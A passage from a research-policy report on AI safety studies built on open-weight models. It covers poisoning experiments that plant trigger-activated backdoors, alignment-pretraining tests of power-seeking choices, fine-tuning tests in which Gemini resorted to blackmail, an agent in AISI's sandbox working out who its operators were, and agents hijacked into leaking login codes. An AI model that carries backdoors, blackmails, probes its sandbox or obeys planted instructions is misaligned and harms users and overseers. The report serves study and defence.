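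*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs far less. The team came from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and some members were also at Oxford and ETH Zurich.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

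The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text from EleutherAI's Pile, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a model that had only been through pretraining. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

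With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

of the training tokens, about 600 times less than the 0.1% in the earlier work. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did nothing to dilute the poison.

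The threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents for every model, so it could have more than doubled between the smallest and largest models without the experiment detecting it. Even that increase would be very different from growth in proportion to the data, so "near-constant" is still a fair description.

The team used Pythia to check whether the result held for another behaviour without training dozens more models. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training and continued for 300 steps, about 0.2% of the full training run, with poisoned text mixed in. The poisoned text was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

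The team varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on largely determined whether the attack worked. But when many poisoned documents fell within the same training step, the attack needed more of them to work, perhaps because the model learns a backdoor over a series of updates. Training on clean text afterwards, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened the backdoor.

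In the Pythia experiment, a restarted model followed the same rule as models trained from scratch. This also gives other groups some reason to trust experiments that save compute by redoing only part of a training run.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed-weight model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

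The study didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that companies do afterwards. Writing gibberish is also much simpler than sabotaging code under particular conditions, for example, and more complex behaviours might take more documents. So although the finding is strong evidence that developers should stop thinking about poisoning in percentages, it doesn't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial assistant.

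No one from EleutherAI is an author. The team thanks EleutherAI "for enabling this research" and names Hailey Schoelkopf, one of the Pythia paper's two lead authors, for her help with the models. EleutherAI was therefore a supplier rather than a partner, but the personal links were closer, since Xander Davies, Yarin Gal and Robert Kirk of AISI had all worked on *Deep Ignorance*, published two months earlier.

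### Whether stories about AI shape an AI

The web contains a lot of text about AI systems, much of it about systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will behave the same way once a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers and users don't want.

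*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The baseline started from EleutherAI's unfiltered Deep Ignorance checkpoint. The other three were the same size and went through the same two training stages.

For the filtered model, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about villainous machines. The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The team trained the other two models on all the web text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's invented documents showed AIs taking a tempting chance to misbehave, while the other's showed AIs considering such a chance but behaving well.

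To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenario questions from texts on AI safety. Each offered two choices, one of which would help an AI gain resources, avoid being shut down or otherwise get its way. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for them. Answers to these show whether the effect of training extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any assistant training.

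| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The most impressive result is in the last row, where the model's misaligned choices on the textbook scenarios fell from 40% to 6% even though it had read no documents about them. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The team suggests that the filtered model had never read about an AI facing such a decision.

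The evidence that stories of misaligned AI do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the baseline, at 45%, had little preference. Adding the stories raised the score to 51%, which is still about chance, and had no effect on the textbook questions. The filtered model provides the best support for the worry, but a blocklist that removes a tenth of the web also removes unrelated material, and the team could do only one run of each model.

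They then gave all four models the same assistant training, using Ai2's published Olmo 3 data: 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the baseline. The team speculates that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away later.

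Adding 500 million tokens of the good examples only at the very end of training gave 15.2% misaligned choices after assistant training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on eleven times as many throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model. Average ability fell by two to four points, but the model trained on the examples throughout lost 11 points on each of two tests, one of school science and one of common sense about objects.

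These results measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose in a one-paragraph dilemma that states both options. The models can't carry out long tasks with tools, which is where misaligned behaviour would do damage. The team also found that the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data starts behaving badly in general.

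Three of the six authors, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and Kyle O'Brien, worked at Geodesic Research, a project of Meridian Cambridge, and Radmard was also at the University of Cambridge. Samuel Ratnam was at Oxford, David Demitri Africa was at AISI and Andy Kim was independent. O'Brien had been a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*. No author was listed under EleutherAI, but the study used its checkpoint, and the acknowledgements thank Stella Biderman for discussions, along with Kirk, Stephen Casper and three members of the Olmo team. Each full run took about 20,000 H100-hours, so reusing the checkpoint saved most of the compute for a fourth run. The study followed *Deep Ignorance* and shared people and materials with it, but was not a formal collaboration between EleutherAI and AISI.

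### The Deep Ignorance models and unlearning

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. It is hard to judge whether a method has worked, because researchers usually don't know how the model would behave if it had never learned the subject. The Deep Ignorance models make that comparison possible. A researcher can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, fine-tune the result on biology papers, and check whether it relearns the subject as slowly as a model originally trained without such papers. EleutherAI lists unlearning among its purposes for releasing the models.

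Published results from outside groups still seem to be few. The most substantial come from Rosati and colleagues, who made the filtered model relearn faster and the unfiltered one relearn more slowly. Their trick is simple. A language model decides which earlier words matter by multiplying a "query" by a "key". If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, then

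(8 × query) · (key ÷ 8) = query · key

and the model's answers stay the same. Fine-tuning, however, now moves the two sets of weights at different rates.

The team counted the updates each model needed to reach 60% accuracy on the questions used for training. The released unfiltered model took 125 updates, and the released filtered model took 150. Rescaling reduced the filtered model's count to 125, while rescaling in the other direction raised the unfiltered model's count to 225.

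This matters for unlearning because researchers often treat slow relearning as a sign that the knowledge is gone. Anyone who uses the Deep Ignorance models as a reference should therefore try several scalings of the weights.

Rosati and colleagues also used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to study forgetting. They trained it on a fixed amount of target text, placed earlier or later among other training data. The later the target text came, the less fine-tuning the model tended to need to recover the skill. The researchers worked at Dalhousie University, Johns Hopkins and other institutions. EleutherAI supplied the models, but neither it nor AISI had an author on the paper.

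*DETER* also compares filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal response to a subject towards a random direction. At every model size, suppression during pretraining took more than twice as much fine-tuning to undo as either filtering or RMU. Finished models like EleutherAI's could not be used for this comparison, which required training new ones.

### How Google DeepMind used Olmo to study Gemini

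Closed-weight developers have their own data and checkpoints, but they can't see how competitors train. Google DeepMind used Olmo to get around this. On 14 June 2026, its interpretability team published an informal research update on supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, often written by another model called the teacher.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and pretraining together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour. The company's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates why deleting the example answers that display an unwanted behaviour often doesn't remove that behaviour.

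The researchers studied three behaviors of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Olmo 3 did not show these behaviors after its own fine-tuning.

To find the cause, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's published fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with a different set of answers. One set was the one Ai2 had used, which came from two Chinese open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each generated another.

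The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted with Gemini's answers but not with Ai2's. The model and the prompts were the same, so the answers must have made the difference. The distress, however, fell when the team used Olmo's prompts, regardless of who had written the answers.

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these with Ai2's got rid of the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when they replaced or deleted the answers to 540 prompts that involved role-play. It seems that when a developer deletes only the worst examples, the model still learns the behavior from milder traces in the rest, so it has to be trained on examples of different behavior instead.

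EleutherAI had suspected that filtering works better for removing precise facts than general tendencies. The Gemini result is consistent with this, as is the success of good examples in Tice and colleagues' study. A teacher model's habits can show up anywhere in its answers. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar test on Olmo alone. Researchers removed suspect examples from a set of 25,000, retrained the model from a late checkpoint, and compared the result with removing examples at random. Goodfire had some success deleting preference pairs, so the pattern may not hold for every stage of training.

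Google DeepMind notes that Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it isn't capable enough, as it almost never recognised the opportunity. This is less of a problem because the main comparison was between versions of Gemini. The version trained on Ai2's answers recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, but was the least likely to take it.

Google DeepMind's account mentions no help from Ai2, but the company used the prompts and answers that Ai2 had published. Without them, it would have had no independent training recipe to compare with its own, and Olmo's weights alone would have been of little use for that comparison.

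### Whether small open models predict large ones

The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. A sceptic can reasonably question whether findings from the small models hold for the large ones.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) traced circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task, through all checkpoints of Pythia models of several sizes. Larger and smaller models tended to acquire an ability after training on about the same number of tokens. However, the tasks were simple, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name.

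Other effects appear only in larger models. Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia answered questions better when the relevant terms were common in its training data. This link emerged about 45% of the way through training in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but was largely absent in smaller ones. Someone studying only the 1-billion-parameter model would have missed it. Data filtering also removed more capability from larger models in the studies of proteins, medicine and cybersecurity, so tests on small models may underestimate its effect.

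The poisoning study addresses the objection better than most because it found a flat trend across a 20-fold range of model sizes. But its largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens and Olmo 3 on almost 6 trillion, so applying the result to Olmo 3 means extending the trend by another factor of more than 20. Current commercial models would probably require extending it further. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment helps a little, but it involved fine-tuning an old model.

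The alignment-pretraining study is much harder to generalize to larger models because it tested only one size, so it offers no trend to extend. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. They cite earlier work suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size. But companies now put far more computing into later training than this study did, which could erase the effect. The finding gives large developers good reason to run the experiment themselves, but is a poor basis for predicting their results.

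Google DeepMind largely avoided the problem by training its own model on the open data. The team still warned against applying its findings about fine-tuning to other model families, so size isn't the only obstacle to generalising.

Smaller models remain useful for causal questions because researchers can train them more than once. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This may help narrow the size gap if someone pays for the training runs.

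## Shared evaluation software and joint government tests

Two teams can test the same open model and get different scores if they word the questions differently or use different programs to mark the answers. AISI publishes its testing software for anyone to use, which makes such differences easier to find. Since November 2024 it has also tested open-weight models together with other governments' institutes, mainly to compare methods.

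### How an Inspect evaluation works

AISI released its main testing program, Inspect, in April 2024. The program has an MIT licence (UK AI Security Institute, *Inspect*, 2026), which lets people use and change the code freely, even in commercial products.

The UK AI Security Institute describes an Inspect evaluation as having three parts. The dataset is a table of questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for marking. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. It can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer marks the answer, for example by comparing text or by using a language model to grade it.

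One small example from the UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can follow who did what in a story. Hannah and Noah enter a patio, where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the correct answer is "pantry".

In the UK AI Security Institute's code for this test, the solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then has the model criticise and revise it. The scorer, also a language model, checks the final answer against "pantry". Inspect repeats this for every story and calculates the share of correct answers.

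A user can test another model by changing only its name in the code. Leaving out the self-criticism step could change the score, even with the same model and stories. Anyone with the code can see whether the test includes that step and copy the setup, which is hard to do from a published score alone.

### Inspect Evals and its users

Inspect Evals is a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. AISI announced it in November 2024 with dozens of tests, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* now reports over 200. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, AISI, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact helped found it.

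Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Others can report a faulty test and upload the logs that show the problem, or add a link to a test they host themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, *Inspect*, had 1,281 stars (users' bookmarks) and 286 forks (copies people have made to work on) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to a snapshot probably from 2025. These counts don't identify the users, so they can't show whether open-model builders such as Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Ai2 rely on Inspect. The evidence of use by other governments is better, because several institutes have run joint tests using Inspect.

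### AISI's other open-source tools

Agents that can run code need a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps them from affecting other computers. In August 2025, AISI released a toolkit for building sandboxes. Isolation is hard to get right, though. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research.

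*Updates on AISI's work*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several more releases. ControlArena, released in October 2025, is a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. Inspect Scout searches transcripts of agents' work. In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which makes public parts of the software behind its evaluations.

Two smaller tools followed later in 2026. Transect helps a tester follow what an agent did and check an interpretation against the transcript. The other, optstop, saves computation by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. Reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes about 100 attempts if a model solves a task half the time, but about 19 if it solves the task 95% of the time, so giving every task the same number of attempts wastes many of them.

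### The joint tests

The institutes' international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that in December 2025 the members agreed to change its mandate and rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

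The table lists three exercises by the network and one by Singapore and South Korea alone. It leaves out the joint UK and US test in July 2026, which measured the hacking ability of one model, Kimi K3.

| Results published | Open-weight models | Who ran the tests | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | School mathematics, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages |
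| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Harmful requests in 10 languages |
| July 2025 | One unnamed model, alongside a closed one | Singapore, with extra runs by France and South Korea | Fraud and data leaks by agents, in 9 languages |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models | UK, EU, Australia | Hacking puzzles |
| January and June 2026 | Unnamed models, alongside closed ones | Singapore, South Korea | Data leaks during routine office work |

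### Same model, different scores

The Llama test used old, easy benchmarks because the institutes wanted to compare their methods. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% and the US 96.4%. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different methods of extracting its final answer, which the three teams found by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together.

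After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The testing software had lowered it by more than six points. A reader comparing two models from separate reports could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference in ability.

The teams also gave the model SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

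F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The model scored 82.7% in the US team's test, 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in the UK's. This time the teams deliberately used different prompts. The US team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave only basic instructions. The US result is closer to the best the model can do, and the UK result may be closer to what a casual user would get. Neither result is a mistake, but a published score is of little use unless the tester also explains how much effort went into eliciting the model's best performance.

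### Languages and AI judges

In the language test, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and checked whether safeguards held outside English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human markers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, but they don't say which model got which score. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but on privacy the English answers were worse than those in several other languages.

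An AI judge also marked every answer. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge accepted because of the warning. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the human marker thought the detail encouraged the user.

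The human marking also had problems. Canada marked the Cantonese answers with Canadian law in mind, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired. A prompt meant to test whether the model would help someone infringe copyright therefore no longer tested that. An institute in a country with a longer copyright term could reasonably have marked the same answer differently.

### Tests of agents

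An agent passed a fraud or data-leak test if it refused a malicious task, ignored harmful instructions planted in a file or website, or handled an ambiguous request safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the closed model and 23% for the open-weight one. The closed model was also larger, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of openness. South Korea tested six more open-weight models and found that larger ones usually did better.

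AI judges were less reliable here than in the language test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with human markers of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other.

For the hacking puzzles, the UK, the EU and Australia used Inspect and an implementation of the Cybench test that the US institute had published. The US did not take part, but its open code gave the others a common starting point. They gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle and then varied one setting at a time.

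Doubling the token limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, lowered Model E's score but hardly affected Model F's. Model F could choose only from its 64 most likely tokens at each step, which may have limited the effect. AISI's shorter summary mistakenly swaps the two models.

Some failures were unrelated to the models' ability. Error messages suggested a technical fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" that was actually called "encrypt.py". Shared software can't fix such errors, since every institute that uses the faulty puzzle will get the same misleading result, so someone has to read the transcripts to find them.

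### Two test systems for the same tasks

Singapore and South Korea instead built separate systems for the same tasks. Singapore wrote its own software, and South Korea built on Inspect. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks, six from each country, such as writing welcome emails for new staff from files that also contain passwords. Each institute ran every task ten times per model. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did the whole task correctly and leaked nothing.

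| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by South Korea | South Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | South Korea's tasks, run by South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B (closed) | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C (open-weight) | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results differ by less than five points, although Baek and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to reproduce results. Each figure comes from about 60 runs, so gaps that small could be due to chance. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks. It handled data safely in nearly every run in both countries, so the difference was in how often it finished the job. One possible cause is that South Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user.

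Other measures differed more. On South Korea's tasks, the open-weight model met 89.7% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 74.2% in South Korea's. Singapore excluded eight runs that reached its step limit, which may have raised its figure. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round with different models and tasks, in which the best model was fully correct and safe in 39.4% of runs in Singapore and 8.2% in South Korea.

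### Why open weights suit joint tests

Anyone can download open weights without permission, so every institute can test an identical file that the developer can't change during testing. Institutes can also test closed models that are already on sale, as they did in the agent tests, but the developer controls which version they get.

Access to unreleased closed models can depend on governments as well as companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted an American review before AISI tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had reversed this request. Such a request could not have kept Llama 3.1 from British testers once Meta had put the model online.

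Having the same weights doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, however. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes,

which would fill the memory of more than ten H100 processors. Testers can avoid buying that much hardware by renting access from a hosting company, or they can use quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Both can change the answers. Singapore and South Korea reached even their open-weight model through an API, so they gave up some of the control that open weights offer.

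*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises testers to record who hosted the model and to compare early results with published scores, in case the host is running a degraded version. It also advises them to improve their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. For software, it recommends Inspect or Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

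### No agreement on release

The network has not agreed on which models developers should release. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of consensus, all about how to run and report tests. They include setting clear objectives, stating uncertainty and considering different languages. The July guide does not cover safeguard tests or the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

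Members also pursue national aims in the network. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement there.

The exercises would have been little help with a release decision anyway, because Meta, Mistral AI and Google had already published the three named models, and after the Llama test the institutes concealed which model got which score. Only government bodies are named as participants, so the tests show that governments can cooperate on open models, but not that the models' builders cooperated with them.

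## The US evaluation of DeepSeek and the dispute over it

CAISI also tests open-weight models on its own, partly because the White House told it to. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encourages American open-weight models, directs CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results. The plan also calls for CAISI to track the adoption of foreign AI, in addition to its existing job of checking such systems for malign foreign influence.

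CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private and built with universities and other agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

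Hartford's essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a political hit piece disguised as science. Hartford makes Dolphin, a model without the usual refusals, and so has a stake in how governments treat open weights. Some, but not all, of the essay's objections are valid given what CAISI did.

### Performance

CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, lists the percentage of tasks these models solved on eight of the benchmarks.

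| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss (open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
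| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and V3.1 solved 54.8%. Opus 4 therefore solved about 22% more tasks, which is consistent with the claim of "over 20% more", although the gap is only 12 percentage points. On each hacking test, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1.

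CAISI later checked its Cybench transcripts for cheating. NIST reports three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online, and none for the two R1 models. Even if each instance had earned GPT-5 full credit for one of the 40 tasks, removing all three would lower its score by 7.5 points, leaving it far ahead of V3.1.

V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests and lost only on hacking. Some of its lead is probably due to its size, which is several times that of gpt-oss. But GPT-5 and Opus 4 can't be downloaded, and for someone who wants a model they can download, V3.1 was stronger than gpt-oss at most things. Lutnick's summary that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" is true only in comparison with the closed models.

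### Cost

NIST found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1, on average, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5. NIST's heading, that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", is therefore based on one model from each country. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* overstates the finding further, reporting that DeepSeek models cost more than "leading U.S. models".

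CAISI compared the cost of completing tasks, although Hartford complains that it alleged a higher cost per token without providing a method. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI's figure included retries and tool calls, which offset much of the saving from DeepSeek's low list prices.

CAISI explained its method more fully when it tested a later model. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, it took the tasks that both models had solved and calculated

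relative cost = DeepSeek's average expense per task ÷ the American model's average expense per task.

The cost of using a model depends on how many tokens it reads and writes as well as on the price per token. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and OpenAI charged $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. Counting output alone, V4 Pro would lose its price advantage once it wrote about 1.29 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 mini.

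This is a sensible way to compare two paid services, but it leaves out money spent on failed tasks and uses the developers' own prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so a customer might pay another company less or run the model on hardware they already own. CAISI didn't measure either cost.

The V4 cost comparison favoured DeepSeek. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI said that V4 was more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability. It would probably not have published this result if it had been choosing its cost comparisons to make DeepSeek look bad.

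### Hijacking, jailbreaks and political answers

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read while working for a user. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on GPT-5 and Opus 4. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

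Ticong gives the rates for one kind of attack. DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, a ratio of about nine. Ratios like this are very sensitive to the smaller number, and an American rate of 3% would have raised this one to about 12. The 37% rate is more useful than the ratio to someone deciding whether to let the model read their email.

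When CAISI sent openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American models to 8%.

CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions and checked whether the answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives as the American models did. Ticong reports that V3.1 did this in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. By those figures, V3.1's rate is about twice the American rate in English and at least four times the American rate in Chinese, so a single ratio is a poor guide for someone who uses the model in only one language.

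Hartford objects that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. CAISI didn't do so because its instructions covered only foreign influence. The test shows that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government positions more often than American models do, but it can't show which country's models are more politically biased overall.

### A Chinese weakness or an open-weight one

Hartford's most important objection is that CAISI presented a general weakness of open models as specific to Chinese models. He argues that open models usually have fewer safety layers than closed ones, and that CAISI would have found this if it had tested Llama, Mistral or Falcon.

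CAISI did test one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. According to its full report, gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" all the DeepSeek models at resisting hijacking. When a well-known jailbreak was used, the DeepSeek models helped with most of the malicious requests, and gpt-oss did not. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but describes no test.

The jailbreak result is good evidence that publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model comply with any request. The hijacking result is less clear, because "matched" could mean that gpt-oss was no better than R1-0528. The factor of 12 came from a comparison with two closed models, so part of it may well reflect the difference between open and closed models. With only one American open model, the evaluation also couldn't separate the effect of a company's nationality from the effect of how much safety training it does. OpenAI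 does a lot of safety training, and Hartford's own explanation for the jailbreaks is that DeepSeek spent less on it.

Later tests fit that explanation better than one based on nationality. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on this Chinese open-weight model, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it answered far more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

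There is also some evidence that an American open model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, has weak safeguards. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found that all three open-weight models did worse than the closed Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud commissioned the study from Superagent.sh and published it on its own site, so it deserves less weight than a test by an organization with no commercial interest in the results.

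Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3. This might show that DeepSeek was at an earlier stage of the same development, but it wouldn't help anyone choosing between the models available in 2025.

### The hosted service and the downloaded file

People can use DeepSeek's app, download the weights, or use a copy that another company hosts. Hartford accepts that the app sends users' prompts to servers in China, but points out that a downloaded model sends no data anywhere. He accuses CAISI of deliberately blurring the difference between the app and the downloaded model.

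Ticong reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local weights instead of using the company's service. The jailbreak results, hijacking results and political answers therefore apply to the downloaded models, and the political answers can't have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

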